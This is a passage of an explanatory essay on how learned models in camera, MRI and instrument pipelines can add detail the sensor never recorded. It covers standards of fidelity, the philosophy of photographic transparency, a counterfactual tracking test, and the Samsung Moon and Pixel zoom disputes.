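# Fidelity requirements for AI that processes camera, audio and instrument data before people see it

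## What happens between the sensor and the viewer

A sensing pipeline is the series of processing steps between a sensor's first reading and what a person sees or hears. Phone cameras, medical scanners, microphones, satellites and telescopes all have one. For decades engineers wrote these steps as explicit rules, such as averaging neighbouring values or scaling up the red channel. Manufacturers are now replacing more and more of these rules with learned models, whose behaviour developers fit to example data. Learned models often clean up dim, coarse or incomplete recordings better than the old rules did, but they occasionally add something that was not there.

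Fidelity means that a pipeline's output agrees with a stated standard of comparison, within a stated limit. Choosing the standard and the limit is hard, in large part because processing has to change a recording before anyone can use it.

### One photograph

When someone takes a photo, light passes through the lens and lands on a grid of light-sensitive cells, 48 million of them on the main camera of a recent iPhone. Each cell measures the amount of light but not its colour, so the manufacturer puts a small red, green or blue filter over each one. A cell behind a red filter records a value for red but none for green or blue.

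In a security post about a new way of signing photographs, Apple (2026) notes that raw sensor values need significant processing before they are usable, such as demosaicing and lens-shading correction (lenses deliver less light to the corners of the frame). So every photograph is processed, and the only choice is which processing to apply.

Demosaicing fills in the two missing colours at each cell from the cells around it. In a photograph that keeps every cell as a pixel, two out of every three colour values are computed rather than measured. This is harmless on a plain wall, but it can add false colours to a striped shirt if the stripes are about as narrow as the cells in the image that falls on the sensor.

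Noise reduction deals with the randomness of light. Photons arrive irregularly, so a cell that collects 100 of them on average will be off by about 10, or 10%, from one exposure to the next, while a cell that collects 10,000 will be off by about 1%. This makes dark areas grainy. The software smooths the grain by blending each value with similar values nearby, on the assumption that real surfaces vary less than noise does. Faint real texture looks much like grain, so the software smooths it away too. In its review of the iPhone 17 Pro, Lux, the company behind the camera app Halide, shows a night shot in which noise reduction had entirely removed the detail of the buildings.

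Phones record a burst of short exposures, align them and average them. Averaging nine frames cuts the random noise to a third. Unlike later steps, this one adds measurements of the scene, but it goes wrong when something, such as a cyclist, moves between frames and the alignment fails.

Tone mapping comes next. The range of brightness from street lamp to doorway far exceeds what a screen can show, so the software narrows it, often by different amounts in different parts of the picture. Sharpening then raises the contrast along edges, and compression discards fine variation that most people would not notice. The order differs between phones, and many merge the frames before demosaicing.

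Some of these steps change the recording far more than others. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) describes a test pipeline that uses neural networks for noise reduction and demosaicing. (ISP stands for image signal processor, the part of a camera that performs these steps.) The pipeline's colour conversion and tone mapping are reversible calculations that don't alter shapes, so the two learned steps cause most of the distortion, and compression adds a little more. Real phones are more complicated because they also merge frames and adjust tone locally. *Learned Lightweight Smartphone ISP with Unpaired Data* (2025) notes that step-by-step processing carries small errors from one step to the next. If demosaicing creates a false edge, for example, sharpening makes it crisper.

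Phone manufacturers publish little about which processing steps use learned models, and mostly in advertising. Apple (2025) said that the iPhone 17 Pro's image pipeline "uses more machine learning" to preserve detail, reduce noise and improve colour, and Lux reports a keynote statement that deep learning now does the demosaicing. For the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple (2026) announced a "new computational imaging pipeline" without listing its parts. Google's *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) credits the 120x zoom of the Pro models partly to the company's "latest imaging models".

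*Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) reports that high-end phones often use software for single steps such as demosaicing and white balance, or for the whole pipeline. *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era* (2026) uses one network for demosaicing, noise reduction and lens correction in a single pass. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) keeps noise reduction, colour, tone and detail enhancement as separate stages, so that a developer can inspect the image between them. In a current flagship phone, noise reduction, demosaicing and zoom are the steps most likely to be learned. It is less clear from outside whether colour, tone and sharpening are learned too.

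Aesthetic preferences also shape the image at this stage. According to RedShark News' *Google Pixel 11 series hits shops*, the Pixel 11's style presets now affect frame merging, sharpening and exposure during capture, whereas older presets were filters applied to a finished photograph. Removing a filter restores the earlier picture, but undoing a merging choice requires the original frames.

### One scan

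A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records radio signals rather than a picture. Its strong magnet and radio pulses draw a faint signal from hydrogen in the body, and each sample of that signal measures how strongly a wave pattern of a particular fineness and direction runs through the whole slice of tissue. Radiographers call the collection of samples k-space. Its centre holds the broad shapes and its edges hold the fine detail. Once the scanner has collected every sample, a standard calculation called the inverse Fourier transform converts them into an image.

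Collecting every sample is slow. A routine set of brain images takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025), and the patient has to lie still throughout. An accelerated scan skips samples, collecting only a quarter of them at fourfold acceleration. If the software treats the gaps as zeros, ghost copies of the head overlap the real one. Reconstruction has to separate the copies.

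The scanner has many receiver coils, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it, and the differences between their signals show where each overlapping copy of the image belongs. Hospitals routinely scan two to four times faster this way. Going faster still, or getting cleaner images at the same speed, requires assumptions about what bodies look like. Older methods use assumptions that experts wrote by hand, for example that most values in an image will be near zero after a suitable mathematical transformation. Newer methods use neural networks trained on complete scans of other people.

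These networks are already in clinics. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (2025) examines DeepFoqus-Accelerate, a product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that uses learned reconstruction to make brain scans four times faster. Çukur and colleagues expect advanced reconstruction to shorten a brain examination to as little as 5 to 10 minutes, which would greatly help children and people in pain and would shorten waiting lists.

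### The problem both have in common

The phone and the scanner face the same mathematical problem, which Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, set out in a general form:

y = f(x) + e

Here x is the scene, f is what the instrument does to it, e is noise and y is the reading. The right-hand side is the forward model, a mathematical description of how a scene produces the sensor's reading, including noise. For the phone, f covers lens blur, the colour filters and the spacing of the cells. For the scanner, it covers the wave patterns, the coils and the skipped samples. Engineers usually know f well because they built the instrument.

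Recovering the scene x from the reading y is called the inverse problem, and often several scenes fit the same reading. Suppose a sensor records only the sum of the brightness of two neighbouring points, without noise, and the reading is 10. The scene could be (5,5), (10,0), (3,7) or any other pair that adds up to 10. Now suppose that only two scenes are plausible where this sensor operates, (9,1) and (1,9), because one point is always bright and the other dark. That knowledge is a prior, which is what a method assumes about likely scenes before it uses the reading. A learned model gets its prior from its training data.

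The prior narrows the endless possibilities to two scenes, (9,1) and (1,9), but doesn't determine which is correct. These two scenes are the feasible set, meaning all the plausible scenes that could have produced the reading. A data consistency check puts a method's output back through the forward model and tests whether it reproduces the reading within the noise. The output (9,1) passes, since 9 + 1 = 10. But (1,9) also passes, as does (5,5), which is not a plausible scene. An output that fails the check contradicts the recording, but one that passes may still be the wrong scene.

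Çukur and colleagues describe reconstruction as minimising the sum of two penalties, one for disagreeing with the recorded samples and one for looking unlike a normal image, with a weight that sets how much the second counts. The fewer samples the scanner collects, the more of the image has to come from the prior, the method's assumptions about what a normal image looks like. Some learned methods map the incomplete scan straight to a finished image, with no explicit step that checks the result against the samples. According to the same tutorial, these methods have reached commercial deployment, while those that alternate a network with such a check are mostly still in clinical validation, though some have been approved. This difference has more to do with speed than with safety, because a single pass through a network is quick.

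Finding out which of the two scenes was really there requires a reference, a trusted recording or known object to compare the output against. For the toy sensor, a second instrument that measures each point separately would do. For accelerated MRI, the usual reference is a complete scan of the same person. Acceleration is meant to avoid that scan, so in ordinary use there is no reference for the patient.

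### Why processing cannot add information

A better model could not work out that the scene was (9,1), because the reading is 10 for both scenes. Whether the software applies a fixed rule, runs a network with billions of parameters or chooses at random, it treats that 10 the same way in both cases, so its output cannot depend on which scene was there.

Information theory states this in general as the data-processing inequality. Call the output z. If z depends on the scene only through the reading, then

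I(x; z) ≤ I(x; y)

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how far knowing one thing narrows down another. If the two toy scenes are equally likely, one bit separates them. The reading contains none of that bit, so no output computed from it can contain any.

Any detail beyond what the reading contains comes from the prior. Suppose the reading can't distinguish (9,1) from (1,9), but (9,1) occurs four times as often. A model that always returns (9,1) will be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That accuracy depends on how often each scene occurs, and the output looks just as sharp when the scene is actually (1,9). If the model is then used somewhere the frequencies are reversed, it will be wrong 80% of the time, with no change in how its pictures look.

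The inequality limits only gains in information, so a pipeline can still lose any amount, as with the smoothed buildings in the night photograph. It gives no reason to distrust merged frames, because a burst of nine exposures records more information than a single exposure. Processing can also be useful without adding information. Tone mapping, for example, can bring out a face in a dark doorway that was in the raw data but that nobody could have seen on a screen.

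A larger training set cannot remove the limit either. Iagaru and colleagues show that hallucinations, realistic-looking but false details, can arise from the inverse problem itself and not just from a particular model's faults. They compute the size of the unavoidable error from the forward model and the range of plausible scenes. The remedy in the toy case is to change the sensor so that it also records the difference between the two points.

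### What changes when the model sits upstream

An error made inside the pipeline differs from a misreading because it happens before anyone looks at the image. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give an example from their work at the FDA in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*. They took a computed tomography (CT) image, reduced its resolution and had a network enlarge it fourfold. The result showed two loops of bowel where the patient had one continuous loop, and a plaque-like structure that did not exist. A trained reader can recognise an artefact from a metal implant, but these errors became clear only on close comparison with the original image, which a radiologist reading an enlarged scan would not have.

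Overall quality ratings are a poor guard against errors introduced by processing, because an image can look as good as before, or better, and still contain them. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of accelerated brain scans processed with Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product that uses a neural network to reconstruct images. Quality matched or exceeded that of the standard scan in 95.7% of image series, yet 84.8% of the accelerated series had new artefacts. In two patients, false signals in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesion there. Many of the artefacts may have been trivial, and they can't all be attributed to the network because the accelerated scans also started from less data.

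An error in the output affects whoever uses it next. Çukur and colleagues describe reconstruction as the first stage of a longer chain, in which other software outlines organs, classifies disease or predicts outcomes from the finished image. Like the radiologist, this software has no access to the missing samples, and it reports its result as a number, which seems even less open to question than the image.

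Errors are harder to catch when many devices run the same model. Random noise differs from one exposure to the next, so a second photograph helps to reveal it. A learned model's errors come from its prior, which is the same on every phone with the same software. Ten such phones pointed at the same distant sign may all show the same wrong letter, so their results should not count as ten independent observations. The problem is older than learned models. Xerox scanners swapped digits in documents in one office after another because they all ran the same compression method.

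## Faithful to the signal, the scene, the eyewitness or the decision

Anyone who calls a pipeline's output faithful has to say what they compared it with. Most uses of the word rely on one of four standards. As before, x is the scene, f the instrument's effect on it, y the reading and z the output.

Under the signal standard, the output must agree with what the sensor recorded. The test is the data consistency check, |f(z) − y| ≤ ε, where z is the output, f is the model of the instrument, y is the raw reading and ε is the size of the noise. An engineer undoes any deliberate changes to the output, such as tone mapping, before running the check, which requires only the raw reading and a good description of the instrument.

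The scene standard requires the output to match the scene in front of the sensor. No image matches its scene in every respect, so someone has to pick a property q, such as the length of a crack or the colour of a car, and a tolerance t. The output z is faithful to the scene x if |q(z) − q(x)| ≤ t. Checking this requires a reference value for q(x).

The eyewitness standard compares the output with what a person at the camera's position would have perceived. Perceptions are hard to compare directly, but researchers can test what people can tell apart. An output meets the standard if a viewer can tell apart the same things in it that the witness could have told apart on the spot, and no others. The standard must also specify the witness's eyesight, how long they looked and how long their eyes had adjusted to the dark.

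Under the decision standard, an output z is faithful if readers make the same decision D from it as from a reference r, D(z) = D(r), in at least a stated share of cases, regardless of how the output looks. Readers judge each case once from the output and once from the reference. The decision might be whether to operate or whether to send a repair crew.

### Where the standards come apart

A phone that gathers light for three seconds can show a green lawn under the moon. The photograph is faithful to the signal and the scene, because the sensor did collect that light and the grass is green. But a person standing there would have seen grey, because the eye's colour-detecting cells barely respond in moonlight, so the photograph is not faithful to the eyewitness. Noise reduction can bring it closer to what that person saw, and Google's Michael Specht uses this argument to defend AI in low-light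 photography in Domus' *What is a photograph in the age of AI, according to Google* (2024).

The eyewitness standard is also less definite than it sounds. In *Photography, Vision, and Representation* (1975), Snyder and Allen wrote that the idea that a photograph shows what we would have seen had we been there "has to be qualified to the point of absurdity", a line that *The Old Question of Anthropology and Photography* uses as its epigraph. The witness would have to keep one eye shut, hold still and see with the camera's field of view. Memory is an even vaguer standard. In WBUR's *Does a picture prove anything anymore?*, a Google manager praised edits that make a photo "better" match a memory, but only the owner can check the match. On the same programme, the journalist Allison Johnson said that a picture of an Icelandic waterfall without the other tourists loses how the day felt.

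A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which human eyes cannot detect, so its pictures cannot be checked against what an eyewitness would have seen. On shiny surfaces, a picture can be faithful to the signal but wrong about the scene. Polished steel gives off perhaps a tenth of the infrared that a matt black surface would at the same temperature, and it reflects the radiation of the room. A steel kettle of water at 95°C in a room at 20°C therefore sends the camera about as much infrared as a matt surface at 30°C. A picture that puts the kettle at 30°C matches the reading but is 65 degrees too low. Such pictures can still support the right decision. An electrician can use them to find a loose connection in a row of identical ones, because the overheated one will usually stand out even if the temperatures shown are wrong.

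Glyn Dewis' *The Smartphone AI Photography Controversy* describes Google's Best Take feature, which swaps facial expressions between shots in a sequence, so that someone who blinked in one gets a better face from another. Each face is real, but the finished picture shows a combination of expressions that no single shot recorded. It is good evidence of who was there but poor evidence that everyone was smiling at once. Ordinary burst merging also combines moments, though usually over a much shorter time. A standard for photographs of a crash or an arrest would therefore have to state how long a period one picture may cover.

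A medical scan can be faithful for one decision and unfaithful for another. Suppose a hospital scans a liver at a low X-ray dose, and the software replaces each value with the average of a block of nine. This cuts the noise to a third if the noise in neighbouring values is independent. The liver's outline blurs evenly on both sides, so its measured volume hardly changes, and a surgeon planning to remove part of it would make the same plan. But real variation between neighbouring values also falls to about a third, which could hide scarring that shows up as a change in texture. A learned model might even add the texture of a typical healthy liver, so the image wouldn't look smoothed.

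Iagaru and colleagues therefore treat hallucination as dependent on how the image will be used. A feature that fails the data consistency check may be unacceptable for measurement but still help a doctor make a diagnosis. In the clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost that they cite, the accelerated scans had good overall ratings but showed worse outlines of the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum. Doctors measure the hippocampus when they suspect Alzheimer's disease, so for that purpose the outline matters more than the overall rating.

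### Walton's argument that we see through photographs

People treat photographs as evidence in a way that they don't treat drawings, and philosophers have tried to explain why. The philosopher Kendall Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, gave the boldest answer. His argument has four premises:

1. A photograph depends on the scene. Had your ancestor smiled instead of frowning, her photograph would have looked different.
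2. This dependence does not run through anyone's beliefs about the scene.
3. Photographs preserve the similarities that ordinary sight relies on, so that people confuse things in photographs that they might also confuse in life.
4. If an object causes a visual experience in this way, the person having the experience sees the object.

Kendall Walton concluded that we literally see our dead relatives when we look at photographs of them, much as we see distant things through a telescope.

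The second premise separates photographs from paintings. In *Arrangement and Timing*, Cavedon-Taylor uses the philosopher Gregory Currie's example of a painter who hallucinates and paints the hallucination, while a photographer who hallucinates still gets a picture of what was there. He also explains why Leland Stanford hired the photographer Eadweard Muybridge, rather than an artist, to find out whether a galloping horse ever has all four hooves off the ground. An artist would have drawn what he believed about horses, and Stanford wanted to check those beliefs.

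The third premise deals with a case Walton himself raised, a machine that detects light and prints a description of the scene. Nobody's beliefs would come between the scene and the text, but reading the text would not be seeing the scene. A reader might confuse a house with a hearse because the words look alike, while someone looking at photographs is more likely to confuse a house with a barn.

Most critics attack the fourth premise. According to Walton's *Looking Again through Photographs*, Edwin Martin objected that footprints and seismograph traces are produced just as mechanically as photographs, yet we don't see feet or earthquakes through them. Currie and Noël Carroll argued that when you see a cup, you see where it is relative to you, whereas a photograph of Lincoln doesn't show you where Lincoln is relative to you. Walton replied that someone who sees a carnation through a long series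 of mirrors still sees it, despite having no idea where it is.

In *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Cohen and Meskin respond to the carnation case by considering what information the process carries, not what the viewer knows. If the carnation moved, the image in the mirrors would change, so the mirrors carry information about its location whether or not the viewer can work it out. A photograph carries no such information, since it looks the same wherever you move it. They conclude that photographs are not transparent, and that they are valuable because they carry information about how things look even when the viewer has no connection to where those things are.

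This seems the better account for judging pipelines, because a pipeline can carry information about some features and not others, while "seeing through" a picture sounds all or nothing. Cohen and Meskin also explain why people trust a particular photograph. Viewers recognise it as a photograph and believe that photographs carry information about appearances. That belief comes from how people have made and used photographs in the past. If phones start to fill in detail, people can keep the belief after the practice that justified it has changed.

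Philosophers of science had a parallel dispute over microscopes. Bas van Fraassen held that we see through some telescopes but not through microscopes, because we can travel to Jupiter and look at its moons but can't shrink to the size of a paramecium and look at it. Hacking, in *Representing and Intervening*, replied that we have good reason to believe what microscopes show, because instruments that work on quite different physical principles give the same picture. Biologists can also act on what they see, for example by pushing a fine glass needle into a cell and watching the liquid come out.

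Both of Hacking's reasons also apply to learned processing. A long lens can confirm what a phone's digital zoom shows in a way that a second phone with the same software can't. A more direct check, as with the needle, is to change something in the scene and see whether the picture changes with it.

### Which premise a learned prior breaks

The premise about beliefs still holds for phone pictures. If a photographer hallucinates a dog in the garden, the dog will not appear in the phone's picture, and the engineers who trained the phone's software had no beliefs about that garden.

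*Generative AI and photographic transparency* (Magnus, 2023) reaches the same result in a harder case. Magnus prompted an image generator for Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat and used the first picture it produced. Lincoln's features in the picture did not depend on anything Magnus believed about him. He argues that even the first premise holds to some extent. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs in the training data would show it, and the generated nose would look different.

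Magnus finds the difference in the third premise. When he misspelled the name as "Ehbruham Lynkon" in a prompt, the resulting image looked little like Lincoln, whereas a photograph doesn't depend on how anyone spells the subject's name. This argument rules out images made from typed prompts, but it doesn't settle the case of a phone that sharpens a distant sign without a prompt.

The nose example is more useful for phones than the spelling one. The generated picture depends on Lincoln through nineteenth-century photographs, while a photograph depends on whatever is in front of the camera when it is taken. A phone with learned processing can combine both kinds of dependence in one picture. The outline of a distant building may come from the camera's reading, and the window frames from buildings in the training data. The first premise therefore fails, but only for details that the reading doesn't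 determine.

Catharine Abell describes something similar in drawing. An artist facing a mountain may copy what is there or use a stock formula for mountains. If the artist uses the formula, the features of the drawing need not depend on that mountain. A learned prior works like the stock formula where the sensor reading lacks information.

The third premise is weaker too. In an ordinary blurred photograph, a distant building might be a house or a barn, and the viewer can tell from the blur that it is unclear which. A learned model may turn the same blur into a crisp barn. If the building is a house, a person could make the same mistake by eye, but without the blur the viewer has no reason to suspect it.

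Dawn Wilson's *Reflecting, Registering, Recording and Representing* (2022) separates two stages of photography, a distinction that fits digital cameras well. The sensor first registers light, producing a register that is not yet an image, and a later stage renders an image from it. For Wilson, the image is a record of the scene only if both stages are "witless", meaning that nobody's judgement about the content shapes the result. Her definition also requires playback, meaning that the process reproduces the pattern of light that the camera registered. A learned renderer seems to meet the first condition because it runs automatically, but any window frames it invents reproduce nothing that the sensor registered, so its picture can still fail to be a record.

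Wilson doesn't think such a failure stops an image from being a photograph. *On what a photograph is* (Kobau, 2025) defines the term more strictly and excludes AI-generated images. The choice of definition makes little difference to fidelity, because a user who needs to read a sign needs a record of the sign.

### The counterfactual test

Cohen and Meskin take their notion of information from the philosopher Fred Dretske and illustrate it with a thermometer. A working thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in, because a different temperature would have produced a different reading. If a second room also happens to be at 72°F, the reading is correct for that room too, but it carries no information about it, because the reading would stay the same if the second room cooled down.

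We can ask the same question about any detail in a processed image, which is whether the output would have differed if the scene had differed in that detail. Suppose two scenes, x and x′, differ in a property q and in nothing else that matters, and the processing g produces the output z = g(f(x) + e). The pipeline tracks q if its outputs for x and x′ differ in q, in the right direction, by more than its outputs vary across repeated shots of one scene.

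A pipeline can fail to distinguish x from x′ in two ways. If f(x) and f(x′) are the same to within the noise, no choice of g can separate them, as with the toy sensor that recorded only a sum. If the readings differ but g turns both into the same picture, the prior has overridden the evidence, and better processing could tell them apart.

Magnus's nose example shows that the test needs one more condition. If the Moon had always had different craters, the training images would have shown them, and a model that fills in craters from its training data would appear to pass. Walton later restated his own claim so that the photographer's mental states stay fixed while the object varies. For a learned model, the tester has to keep the trained network fixed and change the scene after training.

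Accuracy figures alone do not reveal whether a pipeline tracks anything. Suppose that 95% of the speed signs on a road network read 50 and the rest read 60. Pipeline A photographs them from so far away that the two numbers give the same reading, and it always draws a crisp 50. Pipeline B has a longer lens and gets each kind of sign right 90% of the time. A is right more often, 95% to 90%. To measure tracking, subtract the chance of a 50 in the picture when the sign reads 60 from the chance when it reads 50:

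A: 1 − 1 = 0
B: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

A picture from A leaves the viewer's probability of a 50 unchanged at 95%. B makes more mistakes than A, but only its pictures provide evidence. One that shows a 50 raises the probability of a 50 to 99.4%, and one that shows a 60 raises the probability of a 60 from 5% to about 32%.

A plate in a bird guide accurately shows what robins look like, but it contains no information about whether the robin on your fence has an injured wing. Galaxus' *What makes a photo real* similarly calls Samsung's Moon pictures accurate even though the detail doesn't come from the phone alone. Conversely, a thermometer that always reads three degrees high is inaccurate but tracks the temperature perfectly, and anyone who knows the error can subtract it.

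The distinction matters most for the decision standard. If 95 of 100 test scans are healthy, a reconstruction that erases every small lesion can still agree with the reference on 95 decisions. To find out whether the output tracks disease, an evaluator has to count agreement among the diseased cases separately.

The test applies directly to a pipeline and only indirectly to a single picture, because nobody can go back and change the sign in the scene after the photograph is taken. Cohen and Meskin similarly treat information as something that a type of process carries even if some of its products fail. "Photograph" was a good enough type for most purposes with older cameras, but it is too broad for learned processing, because one frame may track the face in the foreground and not the number plate behind it. The tester therefore has to test each kind of detail that someone will rely on, at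 the distances and light levels where they will rely on it.

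## Phone cameras and the source of detail

Zoom shots suit this test well, because people usually zoom in to find out something they can't see by eye. A phone is too thin to hold a long, adjustable lens, so it has one or two telephoto lenses of fixed length and enlarges the picture in software beyond their reach. Any further detail has to come from either more readings of the scene or a learned model's prior, and the two can look the same on a phone screen.

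### Detail from a shaking hand

The toy sensor from earlier, which adds up the brightness of two neighbouring points, gives the same reading for (9,1) and (1,9). Suppose those two points have black on both sides, and the sensor moves sideways by half the width of a cell before taking a second frame. One cell now covers black and the first point, and its neighbour covers the second point and black. They read 9 and 1 if the scene is (9,1), but 1 and 9 if it is (1,9), so the shift has revealed detail finer than a cell.

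A phone gets this movement free from the tremor in its owner's hand. Wronski and Milanfar (2018), in *See Better and Further with Super Res Zoom on the Pixel 3*, explain how Google's software used it:

1. The phone takes a burst of frames. Its stabiliser cancels the large movements, typically 5 to 20 pixels between frames, but leaves the fine tremor. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, report measurements from 86 handheld bursts in which the movement had a standard deviation of about 0.9 pixels.
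2. The software picks one frame as a base and works out how far each part of every other frame has shifted. It has to get this right to within half a pixel.
3. It places every red, green and blue reading where it belongs on a finer grid. A spot that sat behind a red filter in one frame may sit behind a green one in the next, so the merged picture has measured colours where demosaicing would have had to estimate them.
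4. Where part of a frame doesn't match the base, perhaps because a bus has moved, the software leaves that part out. The bus gains less detail, but it doesn't leave a ghost.

On a tripod there is no tremor to use, so the Pixel 3 moves its own stabiliser slightly to imitate one.

The lens limits what merging can do. If it blurs the two points together, both scenes reach the sensor as (5,5), and no movement can distinguish them. Wronski and Milanfar say merging provides most of the extra resolution only at zooms of about 2x or 3x, and Delbracio and colleagues put the gain at no more than 2x. Merging is also harder in dim scenes, because noise makes it difficult to align the frames accurately enough.

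Within those limits, merging passes the counterfactual test. Every value in the merged picture is a weighted average of readings, so if someone broke a pane in a distant window, the readings would change and so would the picture. The software makes assumptions, for example when it blends pixels along apparent edges rather than across them, but these affect only how it weights the readings.

### Detail from a model

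Where merging can't add more detail, the phone has to enlarge the picture it has. The Pixel 3 did this with a small learned upscaler. Wronski and Milanfar wrote that such methods can sharpen straight edges and synthesise some textures, but "cannot recover natural high-resolution details". In 2021 Delbracio and colleagues, most of them at Google, thought that generative networks tended to produce artefacts that were undesirable or even intolerable in a consumer product, though Google put such a network in a phone in 2025.

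That model was a diffusion model. As Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) explains, developers train such a model by adding more and more noise to images and teaching it to reverse the process. The trained model can turn pure noise into a picture of almost anything, and it turns a blurry crop into a sharp picture that resembles the crop.

The toy sensor shows why this looks so much better than older methods. In the earlier case, (9,1) is four times as common as (1,9). A network trained to minimize average squared error would return the weighted average of the two scenes, (7.4, 2.6), which adds up to 10 but looks like neither scene. In photographs, such averages appear as blur. An ideal diffusion model returns a possible scene, giving (9,1) 80% of the time and (1,9) the other 20%. Its output is always crisp, but its squared error is on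 average twice that of the first network.

A writer for Android Authority ran a diffusion upscaler eight times on the same low-resolution, AI-generated face, with the same settings each time. The eyes, eyebrows and hairlines varied enough that the results looked like eight slightly different people. These differences can't have come from the input, which never changed. Repeating a shot is only a partial check, though, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

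### The Moon disputes

The best-known public disputes over invented detail concern the Moon. The Moon always shows nearly the same face to Earth, so a model that has learned that face can draw almost every crater correctly even if the camera records none of them.

Huawei was the first company to face this accusation. PhoneArena's *Researcher finds Huawei P30 Pro's Moon Mode is not what it seems* reports that the phone suggested Moon Mode at 10x zoom or more. In April 2019 Wang Yue, posting on the Chinese site Zhihu, concluded from tests that the mode did more than enhance the picture. Huawei replied, as quoted in Android Authority's *HUAWEI P30 Pro 'Moon Mode' stirs controversy* (2019), that the mode "does not in any way replace the image". It argued that its camera recognised over 1,300 scenarios and that storing pictures for them would take an unrealistic amount of space. This argument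 is weak because a single picture of the Moon takes up very little space, and a network can learn what the Moon looks like without storing a picture.

Peng Lin, founder of the Chinese review site FView, made a more careful complaint that June. He said the phone's algorithm was adding details the camera could not have captured, while Huawei credited them to its 50x zoom. According to Quartz, he wanted Huawei to disclose the additions in its advertising and on the phone whenever someone used the mode.

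In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested Samsung's phones, which were known for their Moon pictures. MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) describes how the user downloaded a sharp picture of the Moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels, clipped the highlights (which turns the brightest areas plain white) and blurred the image until the surface features had almost disappeared. The user then displayed it on a monitor, turned off the lights and photographed the screen from a distance with a Galaxy phone. The photograph showed far more detail than the picture on the monitor.

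The design was clever because the tester had set the maximum detail that could reach the sensor, a limit nobody knows exactly when someone photographs the real Moon. The Moon is about 3,500 kilometres across, so each pixel of the shrunken picture covered at least 20 kilometres, and the blur removed more detail. Merging frames could not recover the lost detail, since every frame showed the same blurred picture.

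A sharpening filter can partly undo a mild blur, so the blurring alone leaves some doubt about where the detail came from. A follow-up test removes most of that doubt. Allison Johnson reports in The Verge that the phone added Moon-like texture to areas that were plain white in the source picture, which had no detail to sharpen.

In another follow-up, described in HotHardware's *Are Samsung’s Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?*, the user put two blurred moons on the screen, one full and one half. Only the full one gained detail. HotHardware took this as evidence that the phone was laying a stored picture over the Moon, but the result would be the same if the phone ran a learned sharpening step only where it detected a Moon.

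Samsung (2023) described more or less that process a few days later. At 25x zoom or more, the phone merges over ten frames. If a feature called Scene Optimizer recognises the Moon, the phone runs a "detail enhancement engine" based on deep learning. Samsung said that it had built the recognition step from images of the Moon in its various phases, as seen from Earth, and that it would not work with clouds or a view of the far side. It did not say what images it had used to train the detail engine, which was the point in dispute. Owners can turn Scene Optimizer off.

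Samsung also told PetaPixel that it "does not apply any image overlaying" (*Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI*, 2023). That may well be true, but, like Huawei's reply, it doesn't settle where the detail comes from. Samsung's explanation ended with a promise to reduce confusion between the real Moon and a picture of the Moon. If Samsung only stops the phone from treating a moon on a monitor as the real one, the Reddit test will stop working, but the phone will process the real Moon as before.

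Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* reports that its writer and more than half a dozen colleagues tried to repeat the result with the same source image and got, at best, a slightly less blurry Moon. The article suggests that the software version, the room lighting, the amount of blur or the monitor might explain the difference. The phones may also have failed to recognise the blurred disc as a Moon. One genuine success is still enough to show that the phone can add detail, but these failures make the Reddit test a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

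The test also can't show how much of an ordinary Moon picture the model supplies, because the S23 Ultra's 10x telephoto lens can capture more detail from the real Moon than from a blurred picture. 9to5Google's *Samsung’s moon photos aren’t completely fake* reports that with Scene Optimizer off the result is blurry and unusable, which suggests that the model contributes most of the fine detail. The article compares the phone to someone doing a 1,000-piece jigsaw using the picture on the box. That comparison is generous, because the phone added texture where the source picture had none, while a person doing a jigsaw only arranges existing pieces.

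Daring Fireball's *Reddit Post Seemingly Proves That Samsung’s Galaxy S-Series ‘Moon Photos’ Are Fake* (2023) adds the simpler argument that nobody seems to get equally good 100x pictures of anything except the Moon. A lens that could resolve small craters should also resolve equally fine detail on a distant building.

Whether the phone's picture passes the counterfactual test depends on the feature. The phone drew texture on a blank patch of the Moon, so its picture doesn't track fine surface detail there, but it didn't turn the half moon into a full one, so the picture seems to track the Moon's phase. Most owners will never notice the added texture, because the real Moon has craters roughly where the model draws them. It would matter to someone hoping to photograph a change on the surface.

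Another Galaxy owner posted a zoomed picture of a distant building with what looked like Chinese or Korean characters in place of some of its windows. PetaPixel reports that a translation tool could not make sense of the characters, and that a picture taken in brighter light showed fewer of them. Nobody established which camera modes were on, so this is weak evidence. But it is the kind of mistake a model would make if it had learned to sharpen text and was given a row of small, dark rectangles.

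### Generated zoom on Google's Pixels

In August 2025 Google released the Pixel 10 Pro, which applies a generative model to distant subjects of almost any kind. Up to 30x, the phone uses its 5x telephoto lens and older methods such as frame merging. Beyond 30x, it uses Pro Res Zoom. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* describes a diffusion model that runs on the phone and finishes within seconds because it takes one step, instead of the many an ordinary diffusion model takes to refine a picture. It starts from the shapes and colours the camera recorded and "fills in the rest of the missing information".

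Google's *Get unbelievable photos from incredible distances with Pro Zoom* lists the telephoto camera at 48 megapixels. At 100x, the phone uses only a twentieth of the frame's width and height, which leaves 120,000 cells, each recording one colour. A finished 12-megapixel picture has 36 million colour values, or about 300 for every reading. Ten perfectly shifted frames would cut that to about 30, if the lens were sharp enough for the extra frames to help. Neighbouring values in a photograph are often similar, so the model doesn't have to invent everything else, but the readings can't determine the fine detail.

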